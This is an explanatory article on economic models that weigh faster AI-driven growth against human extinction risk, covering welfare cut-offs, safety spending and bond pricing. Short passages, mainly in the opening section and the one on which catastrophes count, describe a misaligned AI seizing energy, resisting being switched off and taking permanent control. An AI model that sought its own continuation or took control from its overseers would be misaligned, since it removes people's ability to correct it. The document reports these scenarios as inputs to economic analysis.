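# Extinction risk in economic growth models and its effect on asset prices

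## Growth, welfare and asset prices: the basic ideas

Some economic models of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) include several possible futures. In one, incomes keep growing at about their historical pace. In another they grow far faster, and in a third humanity dies out. Economists use these models to ask whether a society should accept some risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth, and how today's interest rates and share prices would change if investors believed these outcomes were possible.

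All three branches appear on a chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in June 2025. The chart shows US gross domestic product (GDP) per person from 1870 to 2024, with four projections to 2050. The first continues the historical trend of about 1.9 percent growth a year. The second raises annual growth by 0.3 percentage points for a decade, the low end of a range from Goldman Sachs. The other two show a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and changes the economy fast and unpredictably. GDP per person rises steeply in the benign version as scarcity ends, and falls to zero in the other because humanity goes extinct.

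Wynne and Derr called the two extreme lines hypothetical and saw little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either. They thought the 0.3-point line more reasonable, and its effect by 2050 is a few thousand dollars per person. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that no model, regression or even spreadsheet stood behind the extreme lines. That is true of the chart, where the two curves are only illustrations, but economists have now built models with exactly these branches. Professional opinion has also moved since mid-2025. In July 2026 a group including sixteen Nobel laureates warned in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

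Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, described the problem from a policymaker's perspective in a May 2026 lecture, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh argued that economists know how to study recessions, wars and pandemics, but these all leave somebody to rebuild, while extinction removes all future consumption and wellbeing at once. Leigh wanted governments to ask how any new technology affects the yearly chance of extinction as well as productivity. A country that doubles both its GDP and that chance has gained less than its national accounts suggest. Calculating how much less requires measuring income and survival on a common scale.

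### Why one technology appears in both extreme branches

Below, "transformative AI" means AI that changes living standards or human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) define it more strictly, as machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. They also explain why explosive growth and extinction might have the same source.

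Growiec and Prettner argue that growth today depends on making each worker more productive, because production needs human thinking and nobody can add human brains at will. If software could do all the cognitive work, firms could expand that work by building more computers. Output could then grow at close to the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year historically. But managing a firm, governing and commanding an army are cognitive tasks too, and while people still perform them, human speed holds back everything else. Competition pushes companies and states to hand these decisions to machines as well. On this account, a true growth explosion requires machines to make the main decisions, and what happens to people after that depends on the machines' goals.

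Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests. The economic models do not require the AI to be malicious or conscious, although Wynne and Derr describe an extinction scenario in which the machines become "malevolent". Growiec and Prettner give the example of energy. An AI pursuing almost any goal hard enough would use more and more energy, but the supply is finite, people need it too, and in this scenario the AI decides who gets it. Staying switched on also helps an AI achieve almost any goal, so they expect no second attempt if the first system to take control has the wrong aims. Giving an AI the right aims is also hard. As Leigh points out, a machine that follows instructions may still harm the person who gave them. A machine that copies observed behavior may copy impulses that people would disown on reflection.

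The strength of the link between the two extremes is open to dispute. Growiec and Prettner themselves include a scenario in which transformative AI arrives, people stay in charge, growth quickens without exploding, and AI poses no extinction risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford growth economist Jones (2023) relies on a weaker claim, that the gains and dangers are correlated because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be able to destroy us. This correlation is enough for the models to work. Growth may also fund protection, a possibility Leigh takes from work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The danger need not come from misalignment, since people could misuse a well-behaved system. Growiec and Prettner leave out misuse, so their total risk from AI is, if anything, too low.

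### Growth rates and yearly risks

Five symbols recur in what follows.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| g | growth rate | yearly growth of consumption per person |
| δ | extinction hazard | probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far |
| q | misalignment probability | probability that transformative AI, once built, ends humanity |
| γ | curvature of utility | how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer |
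| ρ | time preference | yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less merely because it is in the future |

Papers differ in their notation. Growiec and Prettner, for instance, write m for the extinction hazard and keep δ for the wearing-out of machinery.

Growth compounds, so small differences in the growth rate g become large differences in income over time. At 1.9 percent a year, an income of 100 in 2024 grows to 163 by 2050. If growth is 0.3 percentage points higher for ten of those years, it reaches about 168. At 10 percent a year, the rate Jones uses for a very successful AI, it reaches about 1,190. For comparison, US output per person has risen roughly 18-fold since 1870.

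Yearly risks compound too. If δ stays constant, the probability that humanity survives t years is e^(−δt). The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Leigh cites, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, δ is about 0.18 percent a year.

The misalignment probability q has no time unit. It describes a single gamble, taken when transformative AI arrives, and it is easy to confuse with the figures for "p(doom)" that researchers and executives give in interviews, which may also allow for the chance that the technology never comes. One of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations shows the gap. They assign a probability of one half to each of four things: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that a system which takes over is misaligned from the start, and that an initially aligned one cannot correct its goals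 when they later go wrong. The overall probability of doom is then 19 percent. Given that the technology arrives, it is 37.5 percent, and that second number is the one closer to q. (Their "doom" also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the match is loose.)

### Putting income and survival on one scale

Economists measure how much consumption is worth to a person with a utility function. The usual one in this literature, which Jones also uses, is

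u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c is consumption and ū is a constant. When γ equals 1 the second term becomes log c.

Suppose a person starts with a consumption of 1 and doubles it three times. With γ = 1, each doubling adds the same amount of utility, about 0.69. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and the total gain can never exceed 1, however many doublings follow. Someone with γ = 2 therefore has much less to gain from enormous wealth, and the welfare results depend heavily on the value of γ.

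Curvature also measures aversion to risk, because a person who gains little from extra wealth will not risk much to get it. In the simplest models, it also determines the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, the willingness to move consumption between dates, which equals 1/γ. A person with a high γ who expects to be rich later would like to spend some of that money now.

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. With γ above 1 the consumption term is negative, so without a positive constant ū, being alive would have lower utility than being dead. The size of ū can be estimated from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will pay $10,000 each to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk, the value is $10 million. US policymakers use about this figure, according to Jones's *How Much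 Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). It implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head.

In the earlier paper, Jones divides the same $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old has left, which values each year of life at $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, and Jones chooses ū to match that ratio. The underlying evidence concerns small risks that people face individually. Applying it to everybody dying at once is a considerable stretch, and it leaves out the value of people not yet born.

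With a rate of time preference ρ, welfare t years ahead gets a weight of e^(−ρt). At ρ = 1 percent, the welfare of people a century from now counts for 37 percent of ours, and at 5 percent it counts for less than 1 percent. Leigh accepts the rates of 3 to 5 percent commonly used to compare sums of money, but objects to applying such high rates to lives. At 5 percent, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all eight billion people now alive. Part of the reason these rates suit money is that later generations will probably be richer and so gain less from an extra dollar. That effect comes from γ and g, whereas ρ is the only term that discounts a person's welfare purely because of its date.

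Leigh's lecture puts these pieces into a single expression for social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt.

S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction, and the integral adds up utility over all future time. E is the expected value, which is the sum of welfare in each branch multiplied by that branch's probability. Suppose ordinary growth gives a welfare of 100, rapid growth 120 and extinction 0, with probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent. Expected welfare is 98, so a society that could have ordinary growth for certain should decline the gamble. If rapid growth gave a welfare of 240 instead, expected welfare would be 116 and the gamble would be worth taking. In Jones's model, the curvature of utility determines which case is closer to the truth.

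### From welfare to prices

The simplest asset is a bond that makes one payment at a fixed date. Its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until then. A bond that costs 74 cents and pays a dollar in ten years yields 3 percent. If its price falls to 68 cents, the yield rises to about 4 percent. Prices and yields always move in opposite directions. For long-run questions, economists use the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. The most direct measure of it is the yield on inflation-linked bonds such as US Treasury TIPS.

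What should such a bond cost? Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from the standard pricing rule of financial theory,

V = E[M × payoff].

An asset's price today, V, is the expected value of its payoff multiplied by M, the stochastic discount factor. M is the value today of one more unit of consumption at a given date and in a given state of the world. A safe bond always pays 1, so its price is the expected value of M. A share price can change because M has changed or because expected profits have, and it is impossible to tell which from the price alone, so Andrews and Farboodi study bonds instead.

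In the simplest models, M is the time-preference weight multiplied by (future consumption / present consumption)^(−γ). The table applies this formula to a date ten years away, with ρ = 1 percent and γ = 2. The probabilities are invented, as is the share, which pays 1 under ordinary growth and 5 under rapid growth.

| Branch | Probability | Consumption (today = 1) | M | Adds to bond price | Adds to share price |
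|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, 1.9% a year | 80% | 1.21 | 0.621 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Rapid growth, 10% a year | 15% | 2.59 | 0.134 | 0.020 | 0.101 |
| Extinction | 5% | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Price today** | | | | **0.52** | **0.60** |

On average across the branches with survivors, the share pays 63 percent more than the bond, but it costs only about 16 percent more because its big payoff comes when everyone is already rich and an extra dollar is worth little to them.

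The zero in the extinction row follows from the definition of M. Andrews and Farboodi reason that a human investor gives the payment no value today because nobody would be left to consume it. The bond's price depends on the 5 percent probability of extinction, so two investors could agree on what to pay even if one thinks extinction would mean the loss of eight billion lives and the other thinks trillions. But in the welfare calculation, the size of the loss matters as much as its probability.

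Extinction risk affects the price of a safe bond in the opposite direction from the rare disasters long studied in finance, which are large falls in consumption that leave survivors, markets and some assets that still pay. If consumption fell by a third over the same ten years, M would be about 2, because poor survivors value an extra unit of consumption highly. The risk of such a disaster would therefore raise today's price of a safe bond that still paid afterward, and lower its yield.

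## How extinction and rapid growth are put into one model

An economist using the welfare formula above needs one rule for when humanity might die out, at which point S_t drops to 0, and another for how fast consumption grows until then. Each rule has several versions, and the choice affects both the welfare results and the bond prices.

### Hazards, gambles and safety spending

The simplest way to model extinction is with a constant yearly hazard δ. Jones does this in the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, with an illustrative hazard of 1 percent for every year that society runs a powerful AI. After 40 years, the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent.

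The same paper also has a model with a single gamble. When society adopts the AI, everybody dies with probability q, the probability of misalignment. If humanity survives, it is safe from the AI afterward. With q at 33 percent, humanity has the same 67 percent chance of being around in year 40.

The timing of the risk still matters for most purposes. Suppose every year of human survival brings the same welfare, and the danger ends after 40 years. A 33 percent chance of extinction today cuts expected welfare by 33 percent, whatever the discount rate ρ. If the same total risk is spread over the 40 years at 1 percent a year, the loss is 28 percent when ρ is 1 percent and only 15 percent when ρ is 5 percent, because many of the lost years are far off and heavily discounted. Jones avoids this complication in the first model by treating all the growth and risk as immediate.

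With a yearly hazard of 1 percent, a society could also shut the AI down after 20 years, having run an 18 percent risk of extinction, whereas a single gamble can't be undone. For a ten-year bond, the yearly hazard means a 10 percent chance that nobody is left to collect the payment. With a single gamble, that chance is 33 percent if the gamble comes tomorrow and zero if it comes in year 15, after the bond has matured. If the yearly hazard never ends, extinction is eventually certain, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 22,000.

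In newer models, the hazard depends on what people do. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from having a powerful AI in use and accumulates month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

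In Gan's model, safety research lowers the hazard of every later system. The numbers are based on an illustration by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent during an 18-month sprint. The sprint begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Safety research would have to cut the final hazard 57-fold, or nearly six halvings, to keep it near 1 percent a month. Each halving takes about three months even if a lab devotes all its computing power to safety. But the three-month figure is a judgment, because nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units, as Gan acknowledges.

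*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same 75 percent and applies the hazard only during the sprint, after which the danger ends, perhaps because an AI still under control helps align its successors. Over decades, this is practically a single gamble with a q of 75 percent.

In Jones (2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*), society can also reduce the risk of extinction from a single gamble by spending more on safety beforehand. It should keep spending until the welfare lost by consuming one dollar less equals the welfare gained from the lower risk. In Jones's low-end example, the risk is 1 percent and the future is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Even if a 1 percent increase in spending reduces the risk by only a hundredth of 1 percent, society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income on safety.

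### How automation speeds up growth

Machines have been accumulating for two centuries, but people still have to work with them. Output per person has therefore grown only about as fast as technology has made workers more productive, roughly 2 percent a year in developed countries. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show what happens when this constraint goes away. If machines can do everything workers do, output is

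Y = AK + BL,

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. A now has a concrete meaning, the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 1, society reinvests 40 percent of what the machines produce, and 10 percent of them wear out each year, the stock grows by 30 percent a year. Output soon grows at nearly the same rate.

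Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, uses income growth of 30 percent a year as the baseline for a world with transformative AI. At that rate, incomes would double about every two years and eight months, and in eleven years they would match the rise in US incomes since 1870.

If A rises as well, because the machines also get better at building machines, growth accelerates. In the extreme case, a mathematical singularity, output would become infinite at a finite date. Suppose the growth rate starts at 2 percent a year and rises in proportion to output. Output then doubles by year 25, reaches five times its starting level by year 40 and fifty times by year 49, and becomes infinite in year 50. Limits on physical resources would presumably stop a real economy before then. Jones uses infinite consumption as a limiting case to find out how much even the best imaginable outcome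 would be worth.

The effects of automating research alone are harder to predict. They depend on the ratio of how much extra research effort speeds up progress to how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek take an estimate of one third for the whole economy from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With that ratio and a population growing at 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. But they put the ratio above 1 for software and at around 5 for computer chips. If those figures held for research in general, automating it would be enough to make growth explosive. Even at one third, there could be a burst of rapid progress before growth settles at its long-run rate. They estimate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about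 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

Bottlenecks can limit all of this. Most products need many different tasks, and plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how well tasks replace each other, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.5. At that value, if AI did half of all tasks in unlimited amounts for free, output would double if the other workers carried on as before, and quadruple if the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. With nine tenths of tasks automated and all workers in the last tenth, output would rise 100-fold. These gains would happen only once, and output would stay capped until AI could do every task.

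Electricity, engines and semiconductors automated much work over 150 years, yet US growth stayed near 2 percent. Jones suggests that each great invention may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same for a while. Natural resources seem to be a weaker constraint. They earn less than 5 percent of income today, and Trammell and Korinek calculate that even with a 5 percent share, full automation would raise long-run growth more than tenfold.

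### The three branches as a tree

The basic tree has two forks. Transformative AI arrives with probability p, and if it doesn't, growth stays ordinary. If it does, it ends humanity with probability q and otherwise brings rapid growth. The table shows how the three branches change under different assumptions, all of which are invented.

| p | q | Ordinary growth | Rapid growth, aligned AI | Extinction |
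|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Jones calls rapid growth and extinction correlated, meaning that their probabilities tend to move together, although the two can't both happen in this tree. News that transformative AI is more likely than people thought raises both probabilities, as in the second row. News about alignment changes q, which raises one probability and lowers the other, as in the third row.

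The models treat extinction and rapid growth as two possible outcomes of advanced AI because both depend on the same abilities. An AI with enough knowledge of biology to cure cancer could also help someone design a virus, and Jones imagines one deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. Trammell and Korinek add that automating physical production requires AI systems that can act on the material world without human hands, which makes them both more productive and more dangerous. They also note that people on both sides of the debate about AI risk treat an AI's ability to raise growth as a rough measure of its ability to do harm.

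In some models, rapid growth and extinction can both occur on the same path. In one of Growiec's cases, AI takes control, consumption grows at the high rate for T years, and then everyone dies. Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities, given earlier, divide the probability tree into more branches.

Korinek and colleagues' paper, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, also has three scenarios, but people survive in all of them. In the modest scenario, AI makes US GDP 1.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. The increase is 8.3 percent in the substantial scenario and 32 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

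The paper lists catastrophic risks among its omissions. This is a choice of subject, since Jones, a coauthor, has written extensively about extinction elsewhere. The model also cannot produce a singularity, because physical tasks hold back research and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. The paper gives no probabilities for its three scenarios. These omissions may matter little for planning for unemployment before 2030. But nobody can use the scenarios to decide whether faster AI development is worth the risk, because all three assume that catastrophic risk is zero.

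### Whether richer societies buy enough safety

An older group of models covers dangerous technology in general and how people would respond to it as they grew richer. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, compares scientific progress to Russian roulette. Nearly all new ideas raise consumption, but each has a small chance of causing massive loss of life. Jones considers whether a society that is already rich should keep taking that risk.

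The best growth rate depends on how the value of life changes with income. Jones's later work on AI assumes that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. With γ = 2, doubling consumption would raise that to 13 years of the new, higher consumption. A richer society therefore gains less from the next idea and has more to lose, so it moves researchers from consumer goods to life-saving technology. The best growth rate may be well below the feasible one, or even zero. With γ = 1, the value of life rises more slowly, but still faster than consumption.

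In that model, growth is dangerous only because it draws researchers away from safety work, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out. In a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a larger economy is itself more dangerous in any given year. Faster growth can still improve humanity's chances of survival, because people become rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

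*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model that has no safety policy, in which the yearly risk of extinction depends only on the level of technology. A society that stops growing faces the same risk every year and eventually dies out. If better technology would eventually make the world safe, faster growth shortens the dangerous period. On this view, even going back to the technology of 1924 would be a mistake, because although the world might be safer for a while, people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and all the later dangers again.

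Then they let society give up consumption for safety. A is now the level of technology, which equals the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction they do consume. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α says how quickly technology adds danger, and β says how well sacrifices reduce it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling A doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and puts the entire gain into safety therefore consumes as much as before and faces half the hazard.

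A planner chooses x at every date to maximize discounted welfare. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth comparatively little, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner lowers x, sacrificing some consumption for safety. If γ is above 1, these sacrifices grow fast enough for the hazard to fall toward zero, and humanity has a positive chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Some economists expect a similar curve for pollution, which rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people can afford to clean up.

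Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows at 2 percent a year, γ is 1.5 and ρ is 2 percent. The hazard reaches 0.1 percent a year at about the present day, peaks some 25 years from now, and then declines. Humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival from today onward, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would add about 0.7 percentage points. Greater safety slows consumption growth to an eventual 0.8 percent a year, although technology still grows at 2 percent. They picked α, β and δ̄ to match a commonly cited hazard for today and to make the curve easy to see, so the results are not a forecast.

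The optimistic result holds only if γ is above 1 and β is larger than α. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls so slowly that the yearly risks still add up to certain extinction, and if γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. If β is not larger than α, people could stay safe only by cutting their consumption toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

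Policy has to respond well, too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while technology makes the world more dangerous. Speeding up technology can then reduce a positive chance of survival to zero. International rivalry could have a similar effect. In the 2019 online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries may pay for dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. The model can't be used to answer this objection because its planner has no rivals.

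Researchers have also disagreed about where the risk comes from. In Aschenbrenner's original model, the hazard rose with consumption. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad replied that technology is a more plausible source of the risk. The 2024 version links the hazard directly to technology, and its authors think it withstands Thorstad's criticism.

For AI, the biggest limitation is that the main result concerns state hazard. If the danger comes from inventing new technologies, as in Jones's Russian roulette, then without safety policy the risk depends on the number of inventions rather than the speed of progress, and stopping is the safest choice. Faster progress can even increase the risk if running several risky experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes it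 more likely that faster growth will also reduce the risk from new inventions, but they warn that this result may not hold in other plausible models. They also model all technologies speeding up together, while a race to build AI speeds up one of them.

A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. The argument is that risky technologies already exist, so halting growth isn't safe. This is a good argument against halting progress in general, but a much weaker one for gambling on transformative AI, which would add to the existing risks.

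### Which catastrophes count as extinction

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), on a slide in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define catastrophe to include any event that permanently reduces the world's welfare to about zero, which is broader than human extinction. Gan defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Both definitions cover a misaligned AI killing everyone, but they differ in less simple cases.

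Suppose an AI takes permanent control and keeps people alive. With γ = 2 and Jones's calibration, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's US average, so utility today is 6. If the AI gives people ten times as much to consume, their utility rises to 6.9, and the takeover counts as an improvement in the model. Gan would count it as a catastrophe. The utility function contains only consumption, so an economist who thinks self-government has value must add a separate branch or subtract something for its loss.

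The formula has a different problem if the AI leaves people very poor. Utility reaches zero at one seventh of today's US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, but many people today consume less than that and clearly think their lives are worth living. The formula works reasonably well for Americans deciding about small risks, but it should not be used to judge whether a life of poverty is as bad as death.

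A collapse with survivors enters the model as a fall in consumption, and S_t remains 1 throughout. If a war or an AI accident cuts consumption in half for a generation, utility falls from 6 to 5 and later recovers. In finance this would be called a rare disaster, which affects the price of a safe bond in the opposite direction from extinction risk.

Each person faces the same 10 percent risk of death whether one tenth of the population is certain to die or there is a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones notes that the two cases are equally bad in the standard calculation. Many people would consider possible extinction worse, and their view would lead to a lower cut-off for acceptable extinction risk.

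In some models, the economy could continue after human extinction. Trammell and Korinek describe existential catastrophe as a "complete cessation of economic activity", but in their production function AK remains even when there are no workers and BL is zero. In Growiec's model, too, machines can replace both physical and mental work, so factories could go on building computers, and computers could go on designing factories, after the last person had died. GDP might grow by 30 percent a year. GDP per person would be undefined, because there would be no people to divide by, though Wynne and Derr's chart shows it falling to zero after extinction.

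The welfare calculation and the bond prices must therefore both use human consumption instead of GDP. Consumption can grow more slowly than GDP even when everyone survives. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines, but consumer goods still need human workers. If machines account for a third of the input to those goods, and their number grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by only 10 percent a year.

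## The largest extinction risk worth accepting for faster growth

Suppose an AI would multiply everyone's consumption by ten if it worked and kill everyone if it didn't. A planner might judge the AI by expected consumption, counting extinction as zero. If today's consumption is 1 and the AI ends humanity with probability q, expected consumption is 10 × (1 − q), which exceeds 1 whenever q is below 90 percent. For a hundredfold gain, the planner would accept any risk below 99 percent.

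Averaging consumption is a mistake because it treats a person who consumes ten times as much as ten times better off. This is the same as setting γ to zero, which makes the last dollar worth as much as the first. As Jones points out, a year of life would then be worth exactly one year's consumption, but judging from people's choices about small risks, it is worth about six years' consumption.

Averaging welfare avoids the mistake. Let V(ordinary) be the welfare of a future with ordinary growth, and V(fast) the welfare of a future in which growth is fast and humanity survives. Extinction adds nothing, so the gamble is worth taking if

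(1 − q) × V(fast) > V(ordinary).

The cut-off risk, q*, is the value of q that makes the two sides equal:

q* = 1 − V(ordinary) / V(fast).

The cut-off is 20 percent if fast growth makes the future a quarter better, and 50 percent if it makes the future twice as good. A 90 percent risk would be acceptable only for a future ten times as good, which is much harder to achieve than ten times the consumption.

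### An example without time

In the illustrative table below, consumption today is 1, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, and the AI raises consumption in a single, permanent step. The constant ū in the utility function is 6, 7 or 6.5, depending on γ, so that utility today is 6 in every row.

| γ | Utility today | Utility with tenfold consumption | Cut-off for tenfold consumption | Cut-off for infinite consumption |
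|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

With γ = 2, unlimited wealth hardly raises the cut-off above the figure for a tenfold gain. Utility is then bounded, because 7 − 1/c stays below 7 however large consumption c becomes. People whose utility is already 6 have six sevenths of that upper limit. An extinction risk above one seventh, or 14.3 percent, would therefore reduce their expected welfare by more than any amount of wealth could raise it.

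With γ = 2, no permanent rise in consumption is large enough for people to accept an extinction risk above 14.3 percent, and the rise they would need grows steeply as the risk approaches that bound. They would accept a 1 percent chance of extinction for a 6.5 percent rise. For a 5 percent chance they would need 46 percent more, for 10 percent their consumption would have to triple, and for 14 percent it would have to rise 43-fold.

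Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) has no such ceiling, so a large enough gain can outweigh any risk short of certain extinction. But even a millionfold rise in consumption gives a cut-off of only 70 percent.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), which examines when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. The figures here come from Jones's November 2023 working paper.

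In the first model, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI with the 1 percent yearly extinction risk described earlier. Each year the AI runs also raises consumption by 10 percent, and if humanity survives, everyone consumes e^(0.1T) times today's amount from then on.

Jones finds the best T by comparing the gain and loss from one more year. The gain is 10 percent more consumption. The loss is a 1 percent chance of losing lives that are worth six years' consumption per year, which is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption. Society should therefore start. As people grow richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the loss grows. It catches up with the gain when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. In general, the AI should run until

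v(c) = g / δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at level c.

With γ = 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 only when log c is 4, which requires a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 after consumption rises by 57 percent.

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Chance of survival | Consumption of survivors (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
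| 1 | 40 years | 67% | 55 |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 96% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 98% | 1.27 |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society should never turn the AI on, because the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption and the gain is only 10 percent. Starting is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below 10 percent divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent. The value of γ affects when society should stop but not whether it should start, because Jones fits every version of the utility function to the same value of life today.

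A safer AI can also lead to a higher total risk, because society runs it for longer. With γ = 1 and a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the optimal choice is to run the AI for 140 years, which brings the total risk to 50 percent. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 percent. With γ = 2 and the same yearly risk, the optimal choice is 11 years, with a total risk of about 5 percent. In this case, the total shrinks toward zero as the yearly risk falls further.

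Population size and the discount rate have no effect on the largest acceptable risk in this model, because they multiply the gains and losses by the same amount. Income does affect it. With γ = 2, people who consume half the US average would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent, while people who consume twice the average would refuse anything above about 0.8 percent. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of the work from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones suggests that poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI. The entrepreneurs who build it may also tolerate more risk than the average person.

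The model overstates the benefit of AI by assuming that consumption grows only while the AI is running, so the alternative is permanent stagnation. Jones's second model drops this assumption.

### Infinite growth and longer lives

The second model is the single gamble described earlier, in which society either adopts the AI for good or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or, in the extreme form of a singularity, becomes infinite immediately. The death rate either stays the same or halves, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. Jones calculates the cut-off risk for every combination, using a γ of 1.01 to approximate logarithmic utility.

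| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, the formula behind these numbers is short. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, total welfare per person alive today is

V = 7/r − 1/(r + g),

where r is the effective discount rate. It combines time preference with births and deaths, and is 2 percent in the ordinary future. The first term is the welfare people would have if they were infinitely rich. The second is what they miss because they aren't.

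With ordinary growth, V is 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10 percent reduces the second term from 25 to about 8, so V rises to 342 and the cut-off is 4.9 percent. A singularity removes the second term, so V rises to 350 and the cut-off is 7.1 percent, half the 14.3 percent in the example without time. The cut-off is lower here because ordinary growth would make people much richer anyway.

Halving the death rate raises the first term, 7/r, from 350 to 467, because r falls from 2 to 1.5 percent when more people are alive to enjoy each future year. With 10 percent growth as well, V is 458 and the cut-off is 29 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives, since the cut-off would still be 26 percent if AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent.

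Jones explains the difference by saying that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". A 10 percent chance of extinction removes a tenth of the years people can expect to live, and better medicine adds to those years. Extra consumption only makes each year slightly better for someone who is already well off. If nobody discounted the future, doubling everyone's lifespan would double welfare and justify a risk of up to 50 percent. The discounting in Jones's model lowers that limit to about 25 percent.

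The same logic applies in the first model, where people care about their total chance of dying in a given year, not the cause. If the AI brings a yearly extinction risk of 0.5 percent and medical advances cut the ordinary death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, each person's total risk stays at 1 percent while the economy grows faster. The Markus' Academy (2023) summary of Jones's lecture there describes this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives for consumption.

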